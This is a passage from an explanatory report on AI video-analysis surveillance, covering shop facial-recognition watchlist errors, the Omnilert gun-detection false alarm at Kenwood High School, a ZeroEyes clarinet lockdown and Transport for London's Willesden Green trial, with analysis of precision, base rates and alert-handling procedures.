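The training ban would protect customers, but it would also deny developers footage of real thefts, which their test sets lack. The register would be more useful if it also recorded how each alert ended, because the committee evaluating the trial could then calculate precision.

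Customers would get a notice at the door and the choice to shop elsewhere instead of a right to object. Midy contrasted this with public streets, which people can't avoid. The argument is stronger for a perfume shop than for the only supermarket in a small town. Hervé Saulignac, a Socialist member, complained that the bill's real purpose was to legalise equipment that shops were already using irregularly. Midy had acknowledged that 2,000 to 3,000 French shops used it, though it was "not totally authorised".

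The bill may also have a constitutional problem. Most of its safeguards come from France's law on video analysis at large events, which the Constitutional Council approved in 2023 partly because that law excluded risks to property. The shops bill can't include the same exclusion because its only purpose is to prevent theft.

Midy later tried to add the text to a broader security law, RIPOST. According to La Quadrature du Net, the joint committee of the two houses removed the amendment, and by September 2026 Midy's separate bill had stalled. The group says shops were still installing the software on a large scale.

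### When the accusation outlasts the visit

Veesion says that it deletes its alerts after 30 days and can't recognise a returning customer. Some British shops use a different system, run by the British company Facewatch, to recognise people whom shops have accused of theft or other offences. Cameras at the entrance compare each customer's face with a watchlist of these people, and the system alerts staff if it finds a match.

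Saatchi and Quinn reported for the BBC that in May 2025 staff at a Home Bargains shop in Salford ordered Danielle Horan to leave, saying that facial recognition had identified her as a person of interest. Horan assumed it was a mistake, but more than a week later staff at her local branch in Fallowfield refused to let her in.

A Home Bargains customer was accused of stealing toilet rolls that she had already paid for, according to reports at the time. Home Bargains later apologised. The facial recognition software correctly matched her face to her own picture, but the entry for that picture wrongly labelled her a thief. The BBC article is therefore imprecise in saying that the software falsely identified her as a thief.

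More accurate face matching can't correct the error of putting someone on the list by mistake. If the software recognises a listed person on 99 visits out of 100, someone listed by mistake can expect 99 alerts in 100 visits, and better cameras would raise that to 100.

SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes a similar case. On 29 April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, aged 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods three weeks earlier. CCTV confirmed that his only item on that visit was a £7 packet of cat treats, which he had paid for. B&M apologised and offered a £25 voucher, which he refused. At a Sainsbury's in London, staff responding to an alert about someone else approached Warren Rajah by mistake. Facewatch blamed human error in both cases. That seems accurate, but people write the entries and act on the alerts, so any estimate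 of how often the system goes wrong should include their errors.

A watchlist entry can affect a person in more than one shop. In Big Brother Watch's *Manchester woman falsely placed on a facial recognition watchlist calls for ban* (2025), Madeleine Stone of that campaign group says that such accusations reach all the shops in the area that use the system. Horan's experience shows only that two branches of the same chain shared her entry. The entry was still active more than a week after staff in Salford ordered her to leave, and Long's ban was enforced against him after three weeks.

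Contesting an entry is awkward because the person often doesn't know what it contains. Horan complained to the shop and then contacted Facewatch, which asked her for a photograph. Rajah had to send a passport and a headshot to establish that he wasn't on the list. The company can't look up a face without a picture to compare, but this means an innocent person has to give more personal data to the company they are complaining about.

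British data-protection law lets people ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the national regulator. Big Brother Watch made such a complaint on Long's behalf. The best evidence that a customer paid is usually a receipt or bank record together with the shop's footage of the till. The customer depends on the shop for that footage, and many shops delete their recordings within weeks.

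Nobody has published a reliable count of wrong entries. Big Brother Watch's *Woman falsely accused of theft in a Home Bargains store* (2025) reports that by June 2025 more than 35 people had told the group that facial recognition had wrongly flagged them. That figure can't be turned into an error rate, because it leaves out everyone who never complained and there is no total number of alerts to compare it with. WinFuture's *Ladendiebstahl* (2026) reported in November 2026 that innocent British shoppers were still being banned and struggling to get off the lists.

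The consequences may soon become more serious, because Facewatch plans to alert the police about four seconds after a listed person enters a shop (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). That is enough time to compare two faces, but not to check whether the person actually stole anything.

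## Gun detection in American schools: the Kenwood High School false alarm

There is less time to check a gun alert than a theft alert, and the police who respond arrive armed. On 20 October 2025, armed police arrived at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, 17 minutes after safety staff had cancelled a gun alert there.

The county's public schools had begun using Omnilert's Gun Detect software two years earlier. April Lewis, head of the county's school safety office, told state senators that "seconds matter", according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023). In its announcement, Omnilert (2023) promised "a near-instant response at the first sight of a gun".

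### From 7:04 to 7:23

Taki Allen, aged 16, and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice, eating Doritos that their coach had given them. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert about an object in Allen's hand |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
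| 7:17 | The principal, Kate Smith, reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students' later lawsuit, summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), describes the police response. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four onto their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and the other three boys' backpacks. When the searches turned up no weapon, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

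The claim that police handcuffed all four students comes mainly from the lawsuit, since news reports from 2025 mostly describe one student in handcuffs. Nobody disputes that police handcuffed Allen. Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, quote him as wondering whether he was about to die.

### How a gun detector works

Omnilert's software searches frames from the schools' cameras for people and the objects around them, according to The Baltimore Banner. Object detectors of this kind usually draw several overlapping boxes around the same object, so the software keeps only the box with the highest score.

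The main difficulty is the gun's small size in the picture. For example, a pistol might be 20 cm long and 14 cm high, and a high-definition camera might have a 90-degree view. At a distance of *d* metres, the picture is 2*d* metres wide, so each metre gets 960/*d* pixels.

| Distance from camera | Pistol's length and height in pixels | Share of the frame |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 55 by 38 | 0.1% |
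| 5 m | 38 by 27 | 0.05% |
| 10 m | 19 by 13 | 0.01% |
| 20 m | 10 by 7 | 0.003% |

With this lens, a pistol fills 0.1% of the frame, ZeroEyes' rule-of-thumb minimum, only within about 3.5 metres of the camera. A narrower 30-degree lens extends that distance to about 13 metres but covers much less of the corridor. Many detectors also shrink each frame before analysing it, which leaves even fewer pixels showing the pistol.

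A hand holding a pistol covers much of it. In a small picture, the visible part may be a short dark shape sticking out past the fingers. Maryland's inspector general for education, who investigated the Kenwood alert, gave a similar description of the item in the picture of Allen, saying it "extended slightly beyond the fingers" at a slight angle, near the hip or pocket.

When an object is only a few pixels across, a detector has to rely on the hand and arm around it. This helps it find guns that appear small in the frame, but it also produces false alerts when someone holds a harmless object in a similar way. The inspector general concluded that the hand's movement, position and angle had triggered the alert, and that the software "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat", The Baltimore Banner reported. Even so, the software reported a gun when the object was a bag.

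Matthews adds that the inspector general also blamed the object's reflective properties. A foil bag can show bright highlights next to dark folds, as polished metal does. Blake Mitchell, an Omnilert spokesperson, blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and said the picture still looks like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the picture, and he thought it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert won't release the picture, citing its privacy policy, so nobody outside the case can judge who is right.

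According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Such a score depends partly on how many of the training examples contained guns. If half did, a score of 90% would mean that images like this one were nine times as common among pictures of guns as among pictures of other objects. But if only one in 10,000 hand-held objects at a school is a gun, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.09% that the object is a gun, a correction that a principal who reads "90%" on a phone is unlikely to make.

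Developers can reduce false alerts by requiring the gun to appear in several frames. However, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next. Suppose a detector wrongly finds a gun in 1% of frames. Three errors in a row would happen once in a million times if errors were independent, but about once in 120 times if each error made another in the next frame 90% likely. The rule therefore works poorly when the mistaken object stays still, such as a bag in a teenager's hands, though it works well against a passing shadow.

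Developers can also reduce errors by improving the training data. Footage of people drawing guns in school corridors is scarce, so developers can stage scenes with replicas, paste pictures of guns into ordinary footage or render whole scenes on a computer. Synthetic pictures come with exact bounding boxes, because the program that inserts the gun also records its position. However, a detector may learn to recognise the hard edge around a pasted gun rather than the gun itself. Harmless examples matter just as much, because a detector trained only on guns and empty hands has had no chance to learn to tell a pistol from a phone, a snack bag or a musical instrument.

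### The cancelled alert

After the software flagged the bag, Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the picture, accepted it as a gun, and forwarded it within seconds with a short video and the camera's location. The school system's safety staff then reviewed and rejected it, ending the technical false alert by 7:06. The problems later that evening were failures of communication.

Under the district's procedure, only its central safety department could validate an alert and call the police. Principals received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The district's spokesperson, Gboyinde Onijala, seems to have been unsure of this rule, first saying that Smith had followed protocol by telling the school resource officer, then clarifying that principals should contact the central office.

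Smith had received the alert as a text message. She followed its link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could easily miss the separate text announcing the cancellation. Smith noticed that text only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had already cleared the school grounds.

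The lawsuit alleges that Smith sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school resource officer. A screenshot doesn't change when someone cancels the alert, so everyone who received it saw evidence that was already out of date. The officers who drove to the school were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. That description could just as well have come from a witness, and it omitted both the software's role and the cancellation.

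Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. Alerting more people makes a quick response more likely, but it also lets more people act on their own. Charles County, another Maryland district with the same software, sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. However, the district is much smaller than Kenwood's, and a central team can delay the response if it is slow to answer.

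The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County:

- review how many people receive alerts;
- have staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format;
- train executive staff and police twice a year.

The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. Investigators had been unable to verify that principals received the in-person training the district said it gave before the launch, because the district produced no attendance logs.

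### "Functioned as intended"

Omnilert expressed regret but said that "the process functioned as intended", and school officials also said the technology had worked as it should. They were partly right, since a detector tuned to miss few guns will flag some harmless objects, and a human reviewer identified this false alarm within two minutes.

But the process failed twice if it includes every step between the camera and the principal's phone. Omnilert sells human verification as part of its product, and its own reviewers accepted the bag as a gun. The inspector general also found that the design of the alerts made the cancellation message easy to overlook.

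On 17 November 2026 the four students sued. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the civil-rights group representing them, lists the defendants as the company Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials. The students accuse the police of stopping and searching them unlawfully, the school officials of lacking adequate procedures, and Omnilert of negligence. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until they have proper procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

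The complaint also accuses school officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). This goes too far, because the district had a protocol and its safety department followed it. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, makes the more precise criticism that the principal contacted the resource officer independently after the department had ruled out the alert. The students' strongest evidence may be the missing attendance logs, since a protocol offers little protection if the staff who receive alerts don't know it.

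The students' lawyers recommend that alert systems automatically log every cancellation in the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Either measure might have prevented the police response at Kenwood, even with the same detector. The lawyers also recommend telling officers when a call began with a software alert, and training them not to treat an alert as sufficient grounds for a stop or search.

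All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general reported that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because the software focuses on a moving object and doesn't use race or gender. But a detector that has no information about race can still make more mistakes with some groups, for example if a dark object is harder to separate from a darker hand in poor light. Testing this would require error counts for different groups of students. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which can't be determined by testing the software.

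### A clarinet and a missed handgun

Human reviewers made a similar mistake seven weeks later with a different company's software. On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police. The school went into a "Code Red" lockdown.

The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) quotes the alert, which reported a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "being held in the position of a shouldered rifle". An officer searched classrooms and found nobody matching the description. When officers checked the security footage, they saw that the suspected weapon was a band instrument, according to WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025).

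The object was a clarinet, which is dark, about 66 cm long and has metal keys. Held against the shoulder, it looks far more like a short rifle than a bag of Doritos looks like a pistol, and the camouflage clothing would have strengthened the impression. The description of the posture was apparently accurate, which makes the reviewer's mistake easier to understand. But the alert also described the middle-school student as a man, and officers searching for an armed man could easily walk past a child with a clarinet.

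The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, in a message quoted by GDN Online. The advice is reasonable given how police might respond, but it would not have helped Allen, who was eating, and it makes children partly responsible for avoiding poses that the software might flag.

Omnilert's software had made the opposite error in January of that year, when a 17-year-old opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The student alleges that the software was running but did not identify the handgun before the first shots, and that Omnilert failed to explain adequately how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon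 limit detection. No court has established those allegations either.

With a lower threshold, the software might have detected the Antioch handgun if a camera had a usable view of it, but it would also have raised more false alerts in every other corridor. If the gun was hidden, or too far away to fill more than a few pixels, no threshold would have helped. Human reviewers can't correct either kind of miss, because they see only images the software has already flagged.

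### Thousands of alerts

The Kenwood lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives. The claim is based on the inspector general's report, whose findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police.

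Some of the remaining alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert that required no police was not necessarily wrong. Police may also respond to a false alert. At Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, officers searched the building after an Omnilert alert while staff moved students to a supervised area. The officers found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*.

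Together, the two percentages mean that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags led to a justified call to the police. That share is low mainly because visible guns are so rare in schools. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff received "thousands" of alerts. If that means 2,000, the software flagged about 50,000 objects in two years, or 68 a day. Over the same period, 7,000 cameras would produce about 44 billion ten-second clips, so the software would have flagged roughly one clip in 900,000. That rate is hundreds of times lower than the 0.1% in the earlier worked example. The true rate is somewhat higher because the rollout took until spring 2024, but not by enough to change the explanation.

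Under the same assumption, each of the county's 165 schools would receive about one forwarded alert every two months. A principal might see a dozen harmless alerts in two years and never a real gun. Some people would start to ignore the alerts. Smith acted on one, and a district has to plan for both reactions.

None of these figures measures the software's recall. Julian Jones, a county councilman, said the district and police had shared examples in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes", but he gave no number. WYPR reported in November 2023, as the rollout began, that three guns had been found in county schools "so far", presumably that school year. Students who bring guns usually hide them in bags or clothing, so the cameras might not have been able to detect any of the three.

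Reports of real guns detected elsewhere are equally hard to use as evidence. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms, but the system's accuracy is hard to judge without the number of false alerts and missed guns. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old on 6 March 2026 after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in a backpack. An ordinary camera can't see into a backpack, so the detector was almost certainly a walk-through scanner with electromagnetic sensors, and the arrest isn't evidence for camera systems.

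Stoddard said that Charles County had not had any false positives, but also described contacting parents when an alert showed a child playing with a toy weapon. The claim depends on whether the software is supposed to find real guns or anything shaped like one, because a toy gun is a false alert only in the first case.

### Guns that people may carry

A detector can also correctly recognise a real gun carried by someone who is committing no offence. The most common example in a school is the resource officer, who carries a pistol every day. ZeroEyes can't detect a holstered weapon, so this officer normally triggers no alert. In an emergency, though, the officer draws the pistol and other police arrive with rifles. The software may then produce a series of accurate alerts about the people trying to stop the attacker. A reviewer has to distinguish them from the attacker, and uniforms help,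 but a plainclothes officer looks much like an armed intruder.

Schools are still one of the easiest places to interpret a gun alert. Maryland law bans guns, knives and other deadly weapons from public school grounds, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). The law makes exceptions for people such as on-duty police officers and guards hired by the school board. Almost anyone else with a real gun is breaking the law, so an image of the gun is nearly enough to establish a violation.

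The same software would be much less informative outside a supermarket in a state that allows people to carry guns openly. A rifle on a customer's shoulder might be perfectly lawful there, and the camera can't show whether the customer has a conviction that bars them from owning it. Omnilert also sells its software to businesses and hospitals. An operator in such a place would need to look for behaviour, such as aiming the gun or threatening somebody, because the gun alone would not justify an armed response. (France's Olympic trial raised a related problem in Cannes, where cameras also produced gun alerts.)

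Toys and props are lawful because they aren't weapons. Student actors may carry imitation pistols, and some schools have drill teams with replica rifles. A school can tell its reviewers about a rehearsal in advance, but it can't tell them about a toy it doesn't know a child is carrying. The district says it warned people not to bring look-alikes to campus.

### The price of early warning

Supporters argue that a false alert usually takes a reviewer a few seconds to check, whereas an earlier warning of an attack could save several lives. Chuck Efstration, who sponsored a Georgia bill to require weapons detection at school entrances, represents the district where a 14-year-old is accused of killing four people at Apalachee High School in 2024. He pointed out that courthouses keep screening people even though someone might leave a door open. Students from Apalachee told lawmakers that detection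 systems made them feel safer.

The rule from the section on falls supports this argument in principle. If a correct alert does 1,000 times as much good as a false one does harm, a precision of 0.1% is enough. That ratio is plausible when a reviewer dismisses the false alert, but much less so when the alert sends eight officers towards four teenagers and a sudden movement could lead to a shooting. A fair calculation has to count these two kinds of false alert separately, and the second kind depends more on the district's procedures than on the detector.

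The benefit of gun detection depends on how long the gun is visible before the first shot. If an attacker crosses a car park with a rifle, a warning could give staff a minute to lock doors. If the attacker takes a pistol out of a bag and fires within ten seconds, the two minutes that Baltimore County's staff needed to review the Kenwood alert would be far too long. Skipping the review would save time, but it would also remove the only step that worked in October 2025.

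Baltimore County's three-year contract costs $2.6 million, or about $870,000 a year, which the district could instead spend on counsellors or better locks. Suppose that an attack with a gun visible in advance happens in the county's schools once every 50 years, that the software detects 60% of such guns, and that each detection saves one life on average. The cost per life saved is then about $72 million. US government agencies usually value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million, so the system would be poor value. If such attacks happened every five years instead, the cost would fall to about $7 million and the system would be worth buying. All three assumptions are invented, and the calculation leaves out both the harm from false alerts and the benefit of finding guns that nobody intended to fire. Nobody can currently rule out either attack rate, so it is uncertain whether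 the system is worth buying.

A district could narrow that range by logging, for each alert, whether the object was a real gun, a replica or something else, how long the review took, and whether police responded. It would also need to check old footage whenever staff found a gun by other means, to see whether a camera had a clear view and the software missed it. Real guns appear too rarely to measure recall quickly, so testers could carry replicas past the cameras after hours, at different distances and in different light, after telling the police.

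No independent test of this kind appears to be public for Omnilert or ZeroEyes, and no federal agency tracks the use of such systems. Maryland may be the first state to provide some of this information. Four of its 24 school systems used AI video analysis in 2025, and six more were considering it. The Maryland Center for School Safety planned to gather formal evaluations of effectiveness and bias for a final report due on 1 December 2026.

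## Fare evasion and aggression: the London Underground trial

Few organisations publish counts of the alerts their cameras produce. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, released such counts under freedom of information after a year-long trial of video-analysis software at Willesden Green, a station in north-west London. The software was meant to detect fare evasion and aggression, among other things. Video doesn't show whether someone has paid, and aggression takes many forms, so the developers had to choose visible patterns as proxies for both.

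### Thirty triggers on old cameras

The trial ran from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. WIRED, which reported on the documents in February 2024, counted 11 algorithms. Transport for London's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* lists 11 "use cases", chosen from 77 candidates, with 30 triggers between them. Twenty-one of the triggers were meant to send a live alert to the station's supervisors. The other nine, including all five for fare evasion, only collected data.

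Virgin Media O2 and its partner, Integration Wizards, supplied the system. It used the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old and had no microphones. The software analysed an image every tenth of a second, traced people's movements and attached snapshots with blurred faces to its alerts.

It produced more than 44,000 alerts in all. About 19,000 went to supervisors, or roughly 55 a day, and the system marked the other 25,000 as acknowledged without anyone looking at them. The report gives these counts, which include rehearsals by staff:

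| Trigger or group of triggers | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Entering closed areas | just over 7,000 |
| Safeguarding, such as standing too near the platform edge | over 4,500 |
| Prams | 4,276 |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 |
| Excessive luggage | 226 |
| Stranded passengers | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Wheelchairs | 59 |
| Weapons | 6 |
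| Smoking and vaping | 4 |

### What fare evasion looks like

The developers originally broke fare evasion down into five movements at the ticket gates: jumping over a closed gate, jumping over a part of the barrier with no gate, crawling under a gate, following another passenger through (tailgating), and walking through an open gate without tapping a card. The final report also mentions pushing a gate open.

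Some of these movements are much better evidence of fare evasion than others. Few people with a valid ticket crawl under a gate. But when a gate is open, the only visible difference between a passenger who taps and one who doesn't may be a brief hand movement, which an old camera can easily miss. Tailgating doesn't always save money either. Someone who taps in and then follows another passenger out without tapping can pay more than usual, because TfL charges a maximum fare for a journey with no recorded end.

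Parents with small children caused the most obvious errors. They often go through a gate together, and young children travel free with a paying adult. The software correctly detected two people passing on one tap, so tailgating alerts jumped when children were travelling to and from school. The team marked these alerts as invalid and set the software to ignore tailgating by anyone shorter than the gate.

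That rule uses height as a stand-in for age, which was itself a stand-in for the right to travel free. It should remove most of the false alerts, but a tall ten-year-old would still trigger one, and a short teenager without a ticket would not. The 26,000 fare alerts include some from before the change, and TfL doesn't say how many.

A separate trigger, unrelated to fares, was supposed to flag unfolded folding bikes and e-scooters, but the software could not tell them from ordinary bikes and children's scooters. TfL tested the trigger for several months, with feedback from staff, then switched it off. Height was a simple way to exclude children at the gates, but the battery that distinguishes an e-scooter from a child's scooter may not be visible on a 20-year-old camera.

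The developers also watched hours of recordings to find fare evasion the software had missed, and used those cases to improve the model. Fare evasion alerts then rose sharply, so the earlier version must have missed a lot, but TfL did not publish recall for either version.

TfL also did not publish the system's precision, the share of alerts that were correct. It had planned for revenue staff to review each fare alert, but on some days there were more than 300. TfL then set the system to acknowledge them automatically, citing the volume and the "high accuracy" of the detections. Because nobody routinely checked the alerts after that, and one regular evader could account for dozens of them, the total of 26,000 is not a count of people who evaded fares.

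The software may also have missed most fare evasion. It produced 3,802 fare alerts in June 2023, or about 127 a day, which is roughly 0.5% of the station's 25,000 daily entries and exits before the pandemic. Transport for London's *TfL's crackdown on fare evasion sees increased ticket and payment checks* (2026) puts the evasion rate on the Underground at 5.0% in 2025/26. The years differ and Willesden Green may not be typical, but a tenfold gap is large. Part of the gap probably comes from evasion that isn't visible on video, such as an adult travelling on a child's ticket.

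### From blurred faces to repeat offenders

Station staff did not receive the fare alerts. TfL and the trade unions had agreed on this because they feared violence against staff who challenged passengers. The concern was reasonable, since TfL's 2026 figures show that fare disputes precede about 40% of reported violence and aggression against frontline workers. Even a correct alert can lead to harm if an employee responds by confronting an angry passenger alone.

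For the first six months, the system blurred every face. TfL then extended the trial by six months to see whether the software could help catch persistent evaders. It stopped blurring the faces of people flagged for fare evasion, and asked for a way to link several alerts about the same person and to keep the images beyond the usual 14 days.

The system still did not use facial recognition. A staff member first had to notice a repeat evader and file a report. A revenue inspector would then search the alerts for a matching time and place and send the images to the staff member, who would confirm that they showed the right person. If the inspector found more alerts for the same passenger and a regular pattern of travel, a team could wait at the gates. Any prosecution would rest on the staff member's witness statement, not on the alert.

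This is a sensible safeguard against detection errors, but an employee who sees pictures of only one passenger may confirm a match too readily, especially days after a brief encounter. Showing pictures of several similar-looking passengers would be a better test of memory.

The extension removed the anonymity of the people it flagged, but staff filed only a handful of reports, too few to build a case against anyone for repeated fare evasion.

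### Raised arms

TfL first wanted to detect "acts of aggression" but gave up, partly because it lacked enough training data. Real assaults at one station are rare, and London Underground normally deletes its CCTV after 14 days, so examples don't accumulate. Staff had acted out falls and other events for the cameras, but a few staged fights would cover only a small part of the forms aggression takes. It can be a punch, a shove, a raised fist or a man standing too close to someone, and a camera without a microphone can't pick up verbal threats.

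The team therefore trained the software to detect raised arms, which it described as a common behaviour linked to aggression. This is much easier because raised arms are visible in a single picture. In *Test tube*, O'Malley gives the example of people raising their hands in surrender and calls the substitution a "clever workaround".

Raised arms are a poor sign of aggression. People raise their arms to wave, stretch, put on a rucksack, lift a child onto their shoulders or celebrate. People in distress may also do so to shield their heads from blows, attract help or show an attacker that their hands are empty. In those cases the software may correctly detect trouble but flag the victim. It also misses attackers who keep their hands low.

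O'Malley reports that people raising their arms caused false positives, but considers the method good enough. The low number of alerts partly supports this. There were 66 in a year, little more than one a week, so a supervisor could check every one even if nearly all were harmless. But no workplace violence was reported at the station during the trial, so the alerts provide no evidence that the method can detect an attack on staff.

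TfL found a second use for the trigger. An employee who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to alert the supervisor. This use makes more sense than detecting aggression, because staff can learn the signal in advance and use it deliberately. But the report still lists the trigger as "Arms raised, acts of aggression", and a supervisor who reads that label might think a colleague signalling for help is the aggressor.

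### A machete after closing time

Weapons have a more definite shape than aggression, but real examples are just as hard to find in a station. So TfL worked with the British Transport Police, and a trained firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun in front of the cameras in several parts of the station while it was closed. TfL says it was pleased with the results, given the image quality.

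The software produced six weapon alerts during the trial. Because the totals include rehearsals and TfL reports no alerts about real weapons, all six presumably came from the officer's tests. That would mean a year without a false weapon alert, which is impressive for such old cameras. But the alerts are little evidence of recall, because TfL doesn't say how many times the officer walked past without triggering one. A machete held in plain view in an empty station is also far easier to detect than a knife held against a passenger's leg in the rush hour.

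### "Only 1%" invalid

Supervisors could mark an alert as "Invalid", "Valid (Action Required)" or "Valid (No Action Required)". Transport for London reports that staff acknowledged more than 60% of the alerts they received and that 1% were invalid.

This figure counts only technical false alerts, in which the software reports something that didn't happen. It excludes operational false alerts, which meet the system's definition but are of no concern. Many of these were caused by train drivers, who walked through a gate at the end of the platform whenever a train ended its journey at Willesden Green. The software correctly reported a person in a closed area, and TfL eventually removed that gate from the system. The litter detector was also accurate, but it sent so many alerts about newspapers and paper cups that frustrated staff had it switched off. TfL doesn't say how many of the valid alerts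 required action.

The 1% figure looks low even as a count of technical errors. It amounts to between about 115 and 190 alerts, depending on whether it refers to all the alerts sent to supervisors or only to those they acknowledged. Yet supervisors acknowledged at least 378 alerts about bikes and scooters, a trigger that TfL abandoned because of its "high numbers of false alerts". At least half of those 378 must have been recorded as valid. Supervisors in a hurry may have chosen "no action required" for anything they didn't need to deal with.

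Use of the system was voluntary, and responses fell in the later months. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, so TfL set the system to close any alert automatically after an hour. This improved the recorded response times but didn't get staff to the platform sooner. Staff acknowledged only 36% of safeguarding alerts, which included alerts about people standing beyond the yellow line for more than 30 seconds. They may have dealt with others without touching the screen.

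Sometimes no alerts arrived because the equipment had failed. In one case a processor wasn't working, and in another the system was offline for several days because a SIM card had used up its data allowance. Supervisors couldn't tell from a lack of alerts whether a detector was broken or the station was quiet, so TfL added reports showing whether each camera was working.

TfL nonetheless judged the trial a success. It says that more than 300 alerts led supervisors to make extra announcements asking passengers to stand back. It also says that staff went to help people who had entered closed areas or the track, and that the software detected several real falls. These benefits are plausible, and none required judging anyone's honesty. But TfL did not compare the number of injuries with the number at a similar station or in an earlier year, so it can't tell whether the alerts prevented any.

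### Objections

Big Brother Watch's *London Underground uses AI to monitor commuters' behaviour in a new trail* (2024) quotes Madeleine Stone, who called AI monitoring at transport hubs "a slippery slope towards a surveillance state" and wanted more transparency and public consultation. The trial provides some evidence for her slippery-slope argument, because TfL first promised to blur all faces, then dropped that promise for suspected fare evaders within the year.

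TfL acknowledged in its data-protection assessment that customers may not expect a station to analyse their behaviour. On how much control people would have over their data, TfL wrote "None" and added that an objection would be unlikely to succeed. Notices in the station were supposed to tell passengers about the trial, but they could avoid it only by using another station.

O'Malley is more enthusiastic about the technology but worries that similar cameras could identify individuals or spot political symbols, neither of which was part of the trial. The concern is that connecting a station's cameras to analysis software is the expensive part, and that it is already done by the time someone proposes detecting something new.

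### After Willesden Green

Lydall's *AI trials on Tube to tackle the £130m scourge of fare dodging* reported in December 2023 that TfL planned to expand the trial. TfL later told O'Malley only that it was considering the design of a second phase and that any wider use would depend on a full consultation.

Transport for London's later video projects have concentrated on platform safety. BBC's *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety* describes a trial, under way in January 2025, of software to detect objects on the rails at Custom House station in east London. In a 2025 contract notice, Transport for London set aside £360,000 before tax for a system that combines ultrasonic sensors with video to detect falls and obstructions at the platform edge. Its *Platform Train Interface Trial* (2026) records a contract with Bosch for laboratory tests, followed by a "shadow trial" at a Piccadilly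 line station. In a shadow trial, the system runs without anyone acting on its output, so engineers can count its errors before staff depend on it.

Transport for London (2026) announced in August that it was supporting a separate police trial of facial recognition at its stations, using a watchlist of people wanted for serious offences. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the rail police had scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology.

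To tackle fare evasion, TfL now emphasises payment records and people. Its June 2026 announcement describes a passenger who had repeatedly used a blocked bank card and admitted 181 further offences.

Operation Vector, which began on 5 October 2026, puts plain-clothes officers inside stations to stop people who push through the gates or tailgate. Siwan Hayward, TfL's director of security, said that reports from frontline staff determine where and when the officers go, although the second half of the Willesden Green trial had failed because there were too few such reports. The officers look for much the same movements as the software did, but they can then ask for a ticket. Jaffer (2026) reports in *Inside TfL's crackdown on North Greenwich station's 'barrier bumpers'* that in the first four weeks they stopped 467 people, issued 156 penalty fares and reported 175 people for possible prosecution.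 If nobody received both, about 71% of the stops led to a penalty or a report, and the other 136 people may have had a valid ticket or received only a warning.

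## Crowds, abandoned bags and weapons: the French Olympic trial

Unlike Transport for London, France planned a public evaluation from the start. The 2023 law that allowed video-analysis software at the Paris Olympics also required a report on the results. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) counts false alerts by event and by user and explains what caused many of them.

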